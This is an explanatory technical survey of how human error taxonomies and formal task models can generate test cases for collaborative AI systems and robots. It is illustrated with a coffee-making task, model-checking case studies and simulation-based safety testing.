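# Using human error taxonomies to generate test cases for collaborative AI

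## What are human error taxonomies, and why test AI partners with them?

A human error taxonomy classifies the ways in which human action can fail. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have compiled such taxonomies since at least the 1960s, mostly for control rooms, cockpits and air traffic control. A collaborative AI system shares a task with a person, whether as a robot, a monitor that offers help or a software agent, and has to cope with whatever that person does, including errors. Its developers therefore need examples of human error, and a taxonomy might supply them more systematically than the developers' imagination would.

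Suppose an assistive robot is helping a person make instant coffee. The person's task has six steps: fill the kettle, switch it on, put coffee in the cup, pour the water, stir, and put the kettle back. The robot's job is to bring milk after the stirring, and its developers assumed the steps would happen in that order. If the person pours the water, forgets to stir and puts the kettle back, a robot that waits to see stirring will never bring the milk, while one that takes the returned kettle as proof of stirring will bring milk to a cup of undissolved powder. If the person instead puts coffee in the cup before switching the kettle on, they haven't made a mistake, but a robot that checks each action against its plan will register a fault.

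Researchers often assume that the human partner makes no mistakes. *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own test set for household AI with seven earlier ones and found no human errors in any of the seven. Its opening example is also instant coffee: a woman with a cognitive impairment never stirs, and later picks up a fork to add sugar. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) found a similar assumption in one model of human-robot teamwork and called it "not quite realistic". The harmless swap causes trouble too. Wang and colleagues tried a monitor that followed a plan and re-planned whenever the simulated person left it. It raised an alarm in 62% of the episodes in which the person did everything correctly.

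*Human error and models of behaviour* (Massaiu, 2006) argues that an action is an error only in relation to a standard of correct performance and a particular context. Even well-defined procedures often allow steps to be done in several valid orders, which *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (Bacharidis and Argyros, 2025) describes as a major difficulty for AI that watches people work. Some specialists would drop the term "human error", and *State of science: evolving perspectives on human error* (Read et al., 2021) describes a discipline that is rethinking it. A tester can avoid part of this dispute by asking only whether the person departed from what the AI system expects. Such a partner deviation may be an error, a harmless variation or a sensible shortcut.

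### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorted errors by intention. A person makes a slip or a lapse when their actions do not go as planned, and a mistake when the actions go as planned but miss the goal because the plan was wrong. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, links each kind to a stage of mental work: slips to execution, lapses to storage in memory, and mistakes to planning.

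Someone who reaches for the coffee jar but picks up the gravy granules next to it has made a slip. Someone who takes a phone call after pouring the water and then forgets to stir has had a lapse. Someone who spoons ground coffee into the cup, believing it dissolves like instant, has made a mistake, because they do everything as planned but the plan leaves grit in the drink.

Violations are deliberate departures from a rule or procedure, such as filling the kettle past its maximum line to save a second trip. Alexander studied how people detect pilots' errors and left violations out because a deliberate act needs no help with detection. That is reasonable for a pilot, who already knows about the act. But the kitchen robot does not know, and an overfull kettle can spit boiling water whether or not someone overfilled it on purpose, so tests of collaborative AI have to include violations.

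The boundaries between the categories are less firm than the definitions suggest. Massaiu points to routine violations, where breaking a rule has become so normal that people do it without deliberating. For example, someone who has overfilled the kettle every morning for ten years hardly decides to do it each time.

### Rasmussen's levels and Reason's system

Reason took the framework for his best-known classification from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer. Rasmussen worked at an atomic energy laboratory. He had earlier designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians traced faults in electronic circuits, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026). In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen distinguished three levels at which people control their actions.

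Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious control once a person has formed an intention. For example, most people can pour water into a cup but could not explain how they regulate the flow. At the rule-based level, people combine such routines by following a stored rule or procedure, such as a cookbook recipe, which is Rasmussen's example. They may have worked the rule out from experience or learned it from somebody else, and they can usually report it. People use knowledge-based behaviour when they have no rule for the situation. If a kettle does not heat, for example, the person has to form an explicit goal and test possible plans against their understanding of how kettles and sockets work.

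To show how hard it is to move up to this last level, Rasmussen cited testimony from operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. During the accident, they kept looking for the right procedure, although nobody had written one for what was happening. He also acknowledged that there is no sharp boundary between skill and rule, and that which one applies depends on training and attention. Someone who makes coffee every day does it almost purely by skill, while someone reading the steps off a card is following rules.

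Reason's Generic Error-Modelling System (GEMS), published in 1990, assigns a type of error to each of three levels of performance. Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level, where the person knows what to do but attention fails. Rule-based mistakes come from misapplying a good rule, applying a bad one, or failing to apply a good one. Knowledge-based mistakes occur in novel situations, where the person lacks the knowledge to form a proper plan.

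*A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) summarises how GEMS divides slips into more specific kinds. Most kinds come from too little attention. A familiar routine can take over, as when a habitual tea drinker puts a tea bag in the coffee cup. An interruption can make someone omit the next step, and they may perform the right action on the wrong object because it looks similar to the intended one. They may also forget halfway through what they meant to do, or blend two tasks they are doing at once. Too much attention also causes slips. When people stop after an interruption to check how far they had got, they may misjudge it and skip or repeat a step.

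Reason put habit intrusions, like the tea-bag slip, at about 40% of all absent-minded slips. They are most likely in familiar surroundings during well-practised tasks, and he lists kitchens first among the typical places. Errors therefore take recurrent forms that a tester can anticipate when generating test cases.

But GEMS has weaknesses as a source of tests. Bolton calls the distinctions between its types of slip "fuzzy", and focuses on slips because a clear task description assumes a person trained to do the task. Mistakes are also harder to recognise from outside. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, observed that it is not always obvious what the ideal plan would have been, so people can dispute a mistake even after somebody has noticed it.

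### Hollnagel's phenotypes

In 1993, Erik Hollnagel, another human factors researcher, classified errors by how an action observably departs from a plan, without specifying the cause. The basic categories are nine zero-order phenotypes, each of which an observer can detect from a single action. The definitions below follow Bolton's summary and are illustrated with the coffee task.

| Zero-order phenotype | Definition | In the coffee task |
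|---|---|---|
| Premature start | Starting an action too early | Pouring before the water has boiled |
| Delayed start | Starting an action too late | Pouring after the water has gone lukewarm |
| Premature finish | Finishing an action too soon | Pouring only half a cup |
| Delayed completion | Finishing an action too late | Pouring until the cup overflows |
| Omission | Not performing an action | Never stirring |
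| Jump forward | Performing an action that belongs later | Putting coffee in the cup before switching the kettle on |
| Jump backward | Performing an earlier action again | Adding more coffee after pouring the water |
| Repetition | Repeating the last action | Adding coffee twice in a row |
| Intrusion | Performing an unplanned action | Dropping a tea bag into the cup |

Hollnagel then combined these into eight first-order phenotypes, which an observer can detect only by watching several actions. A reversal swaps two neighbouring steps. For example, the person stirs the dry powder and then pours the water, skipping over pouring and then jumping backward to it. (This use of "jump backward" is slightly looser than the table's definition, because the water had not yet been poured.) A capture is several intrusions that together form part of another routine, such as adding a tea bag, then milk,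 then looking for the sugar bowl. Time compression is a series of premature starts or finishes, as when someone in a hurry cuts every step short. Hollnagel also mentioned second-order phenotypes, built from first-order ones, but did not specify them.

Using a fork in place of a spoon has no row of its own. One can describe it as an omission of the proper stirring plus an intrusion, though Massaiu notes the general problem that every wrongly performed action is also an omission of the right one. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, have separate categories for wrong tools and wrong objects, and Askarpour's version of Hollnagel's scheme includes "replacement" among the simple forms. Bacharidis and Argyros divide errors into procedural ones, which disturb the sequence of steps, and executional ones, where the person does the right step badly. They also report that existing video collections define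 their error types inconsistently. CaptainCook4D, a collection of cooking videos, has a category for temperature errors, which matter in a kitchen but are not among the nine.

### What can be seen and what explains it

Hollnagel's list classifies errors by phenotype, which is their observable form, while GEMS classifies them by genotype, which is their cognitive cause. The same phenotype can have different genotypes. If someone leaves a drink unstirred, the phenotype is omission, but they may have answered the phone, lost their place, believed that boiling water would mix the drink without stirring, or wanted to avoid washing another spoon.

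A test generator can produce phenotypes directly. Given the six steps as a list, a program can delete any step, repeat any step, or swap any two neighbouring steps. This gives 6 + 6 + 5 = 17 altered sequences, a few of them harmless, and requires no knowledge of psychology. Testers call this error injection. Richer versions start from a task model, a structured description of the steps, their conditions and the permitted orders. Bolton and colleagues have automated error injection for such models.

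The 17 sequences don't show how often a real person would produce each one. Estimating that requires a theory of what causes errors. For example, Reason's account of habit implies that a tea drinker making coffee for a guest might well use the tea bag by mistake, while someone who never drinks tea is very unlikely to.

Wang and colleagues built a theory of this sort into their generator. Each part of a task has an activation level, and the simulated person omits the part if its level falls below a threshold. In their profile of an impaired person, the level starts at 0.48 and shrinks by a fifth with each further part, apart from random noise, so later parts are easier to forget. They chose values like these so that the simulated error rates match those from clinical studies. This match does not establish the theory, because a rival account, which Wang and colleagues cite, reproduces the same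 categories of error without an explicit hierarchy of goals. The two accounts could predict different errors on a new task for which nobody has collected data.

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the engineering discipline that tries to quantify human error. Massaiu dates it to the early 1970s, when the nuclear industry wanted to estimate how much operators added to a plant's risk. An analyst identifies possible errors, estimates the probability of each and looks for ways to reduce it. The basic quantity is the human error probability, the number of times an error occurred divided by the number of opportunities for it. For example, a person who leaves 3 of 200 cups unstirred has an error probability of 0.015 for that omission. Analysts adjust these probabilities for performance shaping factors, such as time pressure or poor training, and enter them in the same risk calculations as the failure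 rates of pumps and valves. Massaiu doubts that the figures mean much without an adequate description of the psychology and circumstances behind the errors.

### What makes a test case

A test case needs a situation and a pass criterion as well as a partner deviation. The pass criterion is the rule that separates acceptable responses by the AI system from unacceptable ones.

For the forgotten stirring, the situation might be a full cup of hot water and coffee, with the robot ready to fetch milk. The deviation is that the person puts the kettle back without stirring. A reasonable pass criterion would require the robot to mention the stirring before the person drinks, without taking the spoon. The timing is tricky because the person may still be about to stir. Wang and colleagues count an omission as confirmed only when the person declares the task finished. That suits a benchmark, but waiting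 that long could be dangerous if someone has left a stove on.

If a person puts coffee in the cup before turning on the kettle, the change in order is harmless, and the robot passes the test if it carries on as normal. The test suite should include harmless cases like this alongside real errors, because otherwise a robot could pass every test by objecting to every irregularity. Wang and colleagues warn that false alarms interrupt people and erode their autonomy and trust.

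The taxonomy supplies only the deviation. Somebody has to write the other two parts, and the right response can depend on a cause the robot cannot see. For example, a reminder to stir helps a person who forgot, but it does little for someone convinced that stirring is unnecessary and will annoy someone who has decided against it.

### Three tests of the idea

The most obvious measure of this approach is coverage, the share of a stated set of deviations that a test suite exercises. A coverage figure is meaningless unless the set is named. A suite that applied all nine zero-order phenotypes to all six coffee steps would cover all single deviations of that kind. It could still omit the person who mistakes ground coffee for instant, or the one who decides halfway through to have tea. Askarpour found no widely used classification of human errors, so a suite that covers one list completely may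 cover another only partly.

Developers also need realistic error frequencies to decide which failures to repair first, and counting errors in existing records isn't enough to get them. Alexander found few slips in pilots' incident reports, apparently because pilots notice and correct their slips before anything worth reporting happens. A robot working beside someone would still encounter those slips, but error rates from such reports would make them look much rarer than they are.

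Human error taxonomies also may not transfer well to work with AI. Massaiu explains that the classic division into omissions and wrongly performed actions presupposes a predictable system in which designers have specified the operator's tasks in advance. Coffee-making comes fairly close to that, but a person who gives a software agent a loosely worded request, reads the reply and changes the request has no fixed procedure to depart from. The agent's replies also influence what the person does next, far more than the pumps and valves in a nuclear risk assessment do.

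## How does a list of error types become a set of test cases?

To turn error types into tests, a tester first writes a task model that a program can read. The program then applies each type of error at every place in the task where it could occur. The tester removes the results that are physically impossible, marks the harmless ones, and attaches a pass criterion to everything that remains. The tester then runs the AI system on all the remaining cases.

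### Counting the errors in a cup of coffee

The six steps of the coffee task give 6 omissions, 6 repetitions and 5 reversals of adjacent steps, for a total of 17 altered sequences. An intrusion could be any unplanned action, so the tester has to choose which ones to include. Suppose the tester chooses dropping a tea bag into the cup, opening the fridge and picking up the phone. Each could happen before the first step, after the last one or in any of the five gaps between, which gives 3 × 7 = 21 intrusions and brings the total to 38 sequences with a single error. With ten unplanned actions the total would be 87, so testers who report coverage also have to say which unplanned actions they included.

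People also make more than one error. There are 38 × 37 / 2 = 703 ways to pick two different errors from the 38, and 8,436 ways to pick three. The number of usable pairs is a little lower because some errors can't occur together, such as skipping the stirring and stirring twice.

Whether a result is impossible can depend on how the task starts. A person who skips filling the kettle has nothing to pour, unless water is left from earlier, in which case skipping the step is sensible. Judging whether an error is harmless also takes some thought, as the five reversals show.

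| Reversal | Effect on the coffee | Acceptable response by the milk-fetching robot |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on, then fill | The kettle heats while empty | Warn the person at once |
| Coffee in the cup, then switch on | None | Carry on |
| Pour, then coffee in the cup | None, because stirring comes afterwards | Carry on |
| Stir, then pour | The powder is stirred dry and may not dissolve | Mention the stirring before the person drinks |
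| Kettle back, then stir | None | Wait for the stirring, then bring milk |

Three of the five are harmless. The last of them is still a useful test of whether the robot waits for the stirring.

The listed order is one of nine that make proper coffee. The only requirements are that the person fills the kettle before switching it on, switches it on before pouring, pours before returning the kettle, and both pours and adds the coffee to the cup before stirring. A program that compared people's actions with the list alone would wrongly report an error in the other eight orders.

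### Placing errors by hand and by program

Researchers first inserted errors into task models by hand. In 2001, as Bolton recounts, Fields published a set of error patterns that could reproduce all of Hollnagel's phenotypes. Each pattern is a rule for changing a task model at a step the analyst chooses. In 2007 Bastide and Basnyat defined a language for writing such patterns and supplied one for repetitions and one for post-completion errors, in which a person achieves their main goal and then forgets what should follow, such as putting the kettle back once the coffee is ready. Palanque and Basnyat, in *Task Patterns for Taking Into Account in an Efficient and Systematic Way*, proposed reusing such patterns across task models and then testing the altered models against a model of the system, to check that the system tolerated the errors.

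An expert who places errors by hand will put them where they expect trouble. In *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) objected that the results therefore reveal nothing about errors nobody anticipated. They proposed letting a program insert errors everywhere instead.

Barbosa, Paiva and Campos (2011), in *Test Case Generation from Mutated Task Models*, had already automated the insertion of errors for ordinary web software. Their program reads a task model and produces altered copies, which software testers call mutants. Each relation between steps has its own rule. If one step must follow another, the program swaps them. If the model allows any order, it generates every order to check that the software accepts them all. If a step is mandatory, the program leaves it out. A second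 set of tools then turns each mutant into mouse and keyboard actions and runs them on the real website.

In one mutant test on a hotel booking site, the simulated user chose the hotel before the city. The site allowed this, but when the user then picked the city, the site reset the hotel to "All" and ran a search the user had not asked for. In a mutant test on an estate agent's site, the user left out a search field, and the test failed because the search button stayed disabled. Here the site had behaved well by blocking the error. Testers therefore can't just count failed tests. They need a pass criterion that distinguishes software that breaks from software that prevents user errors.

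Mistakes, where the person correctly follows a wrong plan, did not fit this scheme. To test one on a unit converter, Barbosa and colleagues had to write a second task model by hand, for a user who expects the result to update after every digit. They acknowledged that they had no data yet on whether their mutants matched real users' problems. Fayollas, Martinie and colleagues later examined several strategies for generating tests from task models and applied them to a case of realistic size.

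### A task model that a program can alter

Bolton and colleagues write their task models in a language called the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM). It represents a task as a tree in which activities branch into smaller activities and eventually into single actions, such as pressing a switch. At each branching, the analyst states how the parts relate. The person may have to do them in a fixed order, do them in any order, or do exactly one of them.

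For example, an analyst might divide coffee-making into preparing, pouring and finishing, in that order. Preparing means heating the water and putting coffee in the cup, in any order and with overlap. Finishing means stirring and putting the kettle back, also in any order. This tree accepts six of the nine good orders. It rejects the three in which the coffee goes in after the water, so a generator using it would treat them as errors. The analyst's choice of tree therefore determines what counts as a deviation before anyone generates a test.

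Activities can also have conditions. A precondition must be true before the activity starts. For example, the water must have boiled before the person pours it. A repeat condition makes the person do the activity again, and a completion condition ends it. For stirring, the repeat condition might be "powder is still visible" and the completion condition might be "no powder is visible".

Each activity and action is always in one of three states: ready, executing or done. Stirring is ready until its turn comes, and then it is executing. After the person moves the spoon around once, they stir again if any powder is visible. Otherwise, the activity is done. An activity can also go straight from ready to done if its completion condition already holds, as when the kettle is full before the person touches it. These rules define correct behaviour precisely, and a program can generate errors by breaking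 them.

### Checking every path

Bolton and colleagues use model checking instead of running tests one at a time. An analyst builds a model of the machine, joins it to the task model, and writes a requirement that must always hold. A program called a model checker then explores every state the combined model can reach. If any state violates the requirement, the program outputs the sequence of steps that led there, known as a counterexample. If no state violates it, the program has proved that the model meets the requirement.

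The search needs a cap on the number of errors. Without one, the simulated person could do anything in any order, which would make the task model pointless, and many systems would fail for trivial reasons. Bolton and colleagues remark, for example, that an aircraft pilot can always cause a crash. The model therefore counts the errors so far and allows no more once the count reaches the cap.

Their 2012 generator replaces every action in the tree with a small structure that lets the person do the right action, do nothing, repeat the action, or do any other available action. This covers omissions, jumps, repetitions and intrusions. It leaves out Hollnagel's four timing errors, such as starting too late, because the model has no clock.

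They tried it on a model of a radiation therapy machine loosely based on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine has an electron beam mode and an X-ray mode. The X-ray mode uses about 100 times the current, and a device called a spreader has to be in place to weaken the beam. They required that the beam never fire at X-ray power with the spreader out of place. With an operator who made no errors, the model checker confirmed this in 0.9 seconds after visiting 1,648 states.

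With one error allowed, it found a way to irradiate the patient. The operator means to select the electron beam but presses X instead of E. They notice the wrong treatment on the screen, go back and press E. The spreader moves out of the way, but the power takes a moment to drop, and the operator confirms the treatment and fires before it does.

The operator does everything correctly after pressing the wrong key, but promptly correcting the error puts the machine in a dangerous state. A test that stopped once the operator had corrected the error would miss this. The wrong key was also the only single error that could cause the accident. When Bolton and colleagues excluded it, the unmodified machine passed.

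Their fix kept the beam from becoming ready until the power reached the right level, and the repaired model passed with up to four errors. Finding the original fault was not very surprising, since the Therac-25 had a very similar one and the model included the delay in power. The result for the repair is more informative, because a tester running individual sequences could not have ruled out every combination of four errors.

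### Errors that span a whole activity

Some lapses are awkward to represent as changes to single actions. A nurse who forgets to set one of the values on a drug pump skips a whole activity, which may involve many button presses. A generator that works on single actions may need a separate error for each press, so the cap on the number of errors would have to be high.

Bolton and Bass (2013), in *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, generated errors from the conditions on activities instead. Following Reason's account of slips, they assumed that a person sometimes fails to attend to a condition and acts as if a true condition were false, or a false one true. In the coffee task, someone might stop stirring while powder is still visible, stir again when none is left, or pour before the water has boiled. The generator keeps the language's existing transitions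 between the states ready, executing and done, and adds forbidden ones.

The system tested was a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves pain medication. A practitioner enters a dose, a minimum delay between doses and an hourly limit. With one error allowed, the model checker took 70 seconds to find that a practitioner could skip setting the delay, accept whatever the screen showed, and start treatment with the wrong value.

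Bolton and Bass tried two remedies. In one, the pump refused to start until someone had reviewed the prescription. In the other, the hospital left the pump unchanged and trained its staff to review every prescription. Both passed with one error and failed with two. The first counterexamples were far-fetched, because the practitioner had to mistake the delay-entry screen for the one that starts treatment. After Bolton and Bass removed that error from the model, more plausible failures appeared. With the modified pump, the practitioner skipped the delay when entering the prescription and again during the review. With the modified procedure, they skipped it once and then pressed start instead of reviewing.

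For collaborative AI, this is a reason to test at least some pairs of errors. An AI monitor that asks "Have you checked the delay?" is a review step, which a distracted person can skip for the same reason they skipped the original entry. This makes the two errors much more likely to occur together than if they were independent. Bolton and Bass found no obvious way to prevent these failures.

Their generator cannot reverse two steps within a fixed sequence or bring in a routine from an unrelated task, such as a tea drinker's habit of reaching for the tea bags. It also produces no mistakes, since the person always knows the correct procedure.

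### Combining the two approaches

Bolton, Molinaro and Houser (2019) report in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* that the 2012 generator could not find the pump failure and the 2013 generator could not find the radiation failure. They built a third generator on Bolton's task-based taxonomy, which classifies an error by which rule of the task model the person breaks. They describe this generator as more complete than either of the earlier two.

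| Error | What happens in the task model | In the coffee task |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | A step starts when it should not | Pouring before the water has boiled |
| Omission | A step ends, or never starts, although it is still needed | Leaving the coffee unstirred |
| Restart | An activity begins again when it should not | Refilling a kettle that has just boiled |
| Delay | A step stays in its current state when it should move on | Letting the boiled water stand |
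| Substitution | The person enters a wrong value, or the right value in the wrong place | Setting the kettle to 60°C |
| Misremembrance | The person stores a wrong value in memory, or stores a value under the wrong item | Remembering two spoonfuls instead of one |

The new generator found both of the old failures when limited to one error. It also showed that the earlier repairs to the two machines withstood any single error on the longer list. The analyst can now choose which errors to generate and where, which helped with the third case, an Apache attack helicopter.

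In this model, friendly targets lie on one side of a border and hostile ones on the other. The crew fly to a location, radio it in for clearance, and fire if cleared. The requirement was that they never fire at a target on the friendly side. Bolton and colleagues ran 56 separate checks, which took about 34 hours in total. Most of the checks allowed errors at only one activity or action.

A crew that made no errors never hit a friendly target. The checks that included errors found 39 that could lead to such a hit, but they overlap heavily. In 23 of them, the pilot does something other than ask for clearance, and the cases differ only in what the pilot does instead. Bolton and colleagues sorted all 39 into ten kinds of failure. A tester who reported 39 separate faults in such a system would overstate its problems, and developers who fixed that one cause might eliminate more than half the failures.

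Some of the ten are not very informative, such as the one in which the pilot fires when they should not. In another of the ten, the pilot remembers the wrong location, gets clearance for it and then fires at whatever is in front of the helicopter. This sequence matches the pattern of real friendly-fire incidents involving Apaches, which is the best evidence in these studies that generated errors resemble real ones. The other nine kinds have no counterpart in accident reports. Bolton and colleagues find them plausible but could not test them because they had no helicopter.

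### Why the search grows

The method's biggest limitation is that a model checker has to visit every reachable combination of values in the model, and each added part multiplies the number of combinations.

The models produced by the 2012 generator grew exponentially with the number of errors allowed. For each additional error the analyst allowed, the program added another repetition and another wrong action to the structure around every step, and each addition could be ready, executing or done. Bolton and colleagues tested tasks of only one or two actions, with up to eight errors. The largest test let the person do two actions in any order, with 16 actions available, and it exceeded the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

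The two later generators add transitions between existing states, so raising the cap on errors extends only the range of the error counter. The number of states therefore grows at most linearly with the cap, and in the benchmarks it grew linearly up to 16 errors. Bolton and colleagues present this as evidence that the method will work on complex systems.

That conclusion is too generous, because the number of states each permitted error adds depends heavily on the size of the task. In the 2019 benchmarks, each additional error added about 56 states for a task with one action, about 4,500 with two actions, and about 30 million with four. These were deliberately hard cases, with overlapping actions and conditions at every level, and the number of states would grow more slowly for a task with a fixed order. But the coffee task has six actions, and the model does not yet include a robot, which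 would add more states.

A longer list of errors also takes more computation to check. To check the repaired pump for a single error, the 2013 generator visited about 43 million states and took 24 minutes. The 2019 generator visited 1.2 billion states and took almost three hours, even on a more powerful computer. In the helicopter study, generating errors at one place at a time kept the average check to 36 minutes, but those checks could not find failures that require errors at two different places.

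### When the partner is an adaptive AI system

Unlike the pump and the radiation machine, a collaborative AI system may not do the same thing every time, and it may have no written operating instructions.

Suppose the kitchen robot learns over a month that its owner tends to forget the stirring, and starts doing it for them. The person is now correct to skip it, and if they stir anyway they may collide with the robot's arm. The old task model would generate the wrong errors, and the analyst would have to revise it each time the robot changed its habits. A language model might make the revisions easy to draft, but someone would still have to check them, because any permitted order of steps missing from the draft would be wrongly treated as an error.

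The system model is a bigger obstacle. Bolton and Bass reduced every number in a prescription to "correct" or "incorrect" to keep the pump model small enough to search. A robot that watches a kitchen through a camera has no such short list of states. An analyst could reduce them to whether the robot believes the person has stirred, but the model must allow that belief to be wrong at any time. Otherwise, the proof will hold only if the robot's vision is perfect.

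Model checking also does a poor job of simulating what people do after an error. If the simulated person reaches a point where the task model gives them nothing to do, the 2012 method abandons that path. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that real people in that position try again, start over or give up. An AI partner should help at exactly this point.

Some parts of a collaborative system may still be simple enough to check, such as a rule that stops the robot's arm whenever a hand is near the kettle. An analyst could model that rule, let the learned part of the robot request any movement, and search for a sequence of human errors that defeats the rule. If the search finds none, the result holds for whatever the robot learns later, provided that the sensor works as modelled.

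For the rest, testers can use simulation instead. They have a simulated person act out the 38 altered sequences and run the actual AI system against them. This doesn't require a model of the system's internals, and it can catch software faults that an idealised model would leave out.

Simulation can't provide that proof, because a passing run shows only that the system coped on that occasion, and an adaptive system may respond differently the next time. If none of 300 independent runs of a sequence fails, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate for that sequence is below about 1%. Testing all 38 single errors this way takes 11,400 runs, and testing the 703 pairs takes about 211,000. That many runs is feasible in a fast simulator but not with a physical robot and a real kettle.

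A fixed script also can't react to what the robot says. If the robot says "You haven't stirred yet", the scripted person will put the kettle back regardless, and the tester doesn't learn whether the reminder would have worked. The simulated person therefore needs rules for reacting to the robot as well as a list of errors to make.

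## How are worker errors simulated to test collaborative robots?

Factory robots have traditionally worked behind fences, so a worker could not end up in a robot's path through a slip. A collaborative robot shares its workspace with people and relies on sensors instead. For example, a laser scanner sends a stop signal when somebody steps into a zone around the robot. The signal takes a moment to arrive and the arm takes a moment to halt, so the zone must be wide enough that the robot stops before anyone can reach it.

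Workers can accidentally bypass this protection. They may lean over the edge of the zone to pick something up, carry a part back before a vehicle has passed, or forget a step that required them to wait. Safety standards require designers to analyse such errors as well as the normal workflow before a robot goes into service, as Huck, Ledermann and Kröger note in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021). But most errors do no harm, because the robot is somewhere else or standing still. Testers need a way to find the few dangerous ones, preferably before anyone builds the cell.

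### Guide words on a diagram

One approach needs no simulator. The process industries have long used a method called HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), in which analysts combine each property of a plant with a guide word and ask what would happen. For instance, they combine "flow" with "reverse" to consider a product running backwards through a pipe. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applied the guide words to diagrams in UML, a standard graphical notation for software design. The diagrams list the conditions for each task and the "messages" between person and robot, which include physical contact such as a pull on a handle.

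Guiochet's main example is MIRAS, a robotic walker that helps frail patients stand up, walk and sit down. One condition for standing up is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place, so the patient may fall. Standing up has nine conditions, and six guide words apply to conditions, so the analyst has 54 deviations to consider for that part of the task alone.

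Guiochet's laboratory used the method in three projects. The table adds together the deviations from task conditions and from messages.

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Mobile arm for workshops | Robotic walker | Mobile arm that moves boxes of parts |
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations the analyst could interpret | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Deviations that led to a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
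| Hazards identified | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each study took one analyst less than half a month. The share of deviations that the analyst could interpret fell from 45% in PHRIENDS to 6% in SAPHARI, although Guiochet describes the three sets of diagrams as almost equally complex. A different person did each analysis, so much of that gap may be due to differences between analysts. The SAPHARI analysis still yielded the most hazards, so a long list of deviations is weak evidence that a study was thorough.

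In a conventional workshop on the walker, a safety analyst and robot experts had found six hazards. HAZOP-UML found those six and ten more, including the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency, but the number of hazards both methods missed is unknown.

The guide words resemble Hollnagel's phenotypes. "No" corresponds to an omission, "early" to a premature start and "reverse" to a reversal. In PHRIENDS, the analyst could interpret an omitted message in 75 of 91 cases, but a message sent too often in only 7. However, the guide words apply to the robot's messages too, so many of the deviations are machine faults. The analyst also has to guess the consequences of a deviation, such as whether the arm would stop in time if a worker reached in early.

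### Operators who make errors in a formal model

Bolton and colleagues had used an exhaustive approach for medical devices, and Askarpour and several colleagues applied it to people standing near robots. They wrote simple error phenotypes in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen, and checked the operator and the robot together against a physical safety requirement. In *Formal model of human erroneous behavior for safety analysis in collaborative robotics*, Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues (2019) extended the range of operator errors and tried the method on two real-life cases. They intended engineers to keep revising a design until it addressed every plausible error.

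Phenotypes were a practical choice because, according to Askarpour's review, psychologists' simulations of the mind are so detailed that converting them into a checkable model takes a lot of work and simplification. One of them, SOAR, permits only one operation at a time, while a real worker can signal to a robot and walk towards it at the same time. But the review criticises an earlier attempt to add phenotypes by hand for producing too many false negatives, and suggests giving each phenotype a probability. A later model for service robots lets designers set how likely each type of error is.

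However, formal models usually leave out the shape of the robot's arm and the force of a collision. These details can determine whether a worker who reaches in early gets a bruise, a broken wrist or no injury.

### Testing a handover

Testers can include worker errors in a physics simulation. In *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2016) used one to test the software of BERT2, a robot torso with two arms that hands objects to people. The person gives a voice command, the robot picks up the object and holds it out, and the person gives a second command. The robot then checks whether the person is looking at the object, has a hand near it and is pulling on it. It should let go only if all three are true. The simulated person could fail any of these checks, not give a command, or leave halfway through.

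To generate each test, Araiza-Illan and colleagues first produced an abstract sequence, such as "give the command, wait, look at the object", and then filled in numbers, such as the angle of the head. They compared three ways of producing the abstract sequences.

Araiza-Illan and colleagues first tested a robot handing over an object with 100 random sequences of simulated human actions. The simulated person never did everything right in the same test, so the robot never had to let go of the object. The same was true in another 100 sequences in which the person always activated the robot. The researchers then used a model checker to find paths through a model of the handover, including ones that ended in a release, and turned the person's part of each path into a test. Four of these tests exercised every requirement on their list. In one of the four, the robot hit the person while its hand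 was moving faster than the safety limit of 250 mm per second.

A simulated worker who acts at random rarely gets far enough into the task for an interesting error to matter. Error injection avoids this problem by starting with a correct sequence of actions and inserting errors into it.

The random tests were still worth running because in two of them the robot closed its gripper while the person's hand was too near, which happened in no other test. A model of people who follow the handover protocol leaves out much of what people do when they ignore it. The robot also broke the speed limit in all 204 tests, so human error was not necessary to expose that flaw.

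### A virtual worker in search of accidents

In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020) made the simulated worker seek out danger. They modelled an industrial robot cell with fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain, and built one safety flaw into each of three versions. In one, they removed part of a fence so that a worker could lean around the rest of it and over the scanner's zone.

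The virtual worker could combine five walking movements with six upper-body positions, which gives 30 possible actions. Each run had eight actions, so there were 30⁸, or about 656 billion, possible sequences. An algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search chose which sequences to try. It builds a tree of the sequences it has tried and returns more often to branches that earned a high reward. The reward rose as the robot got closer to the worker and moved faster.

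Huck and colleagues ran each search ten times on each flaw, with up to 200 attempts per run. Random search found the flaw in 14 of its 30 runs, while two versions of the tree search found it in 28 and 29 of theirs.

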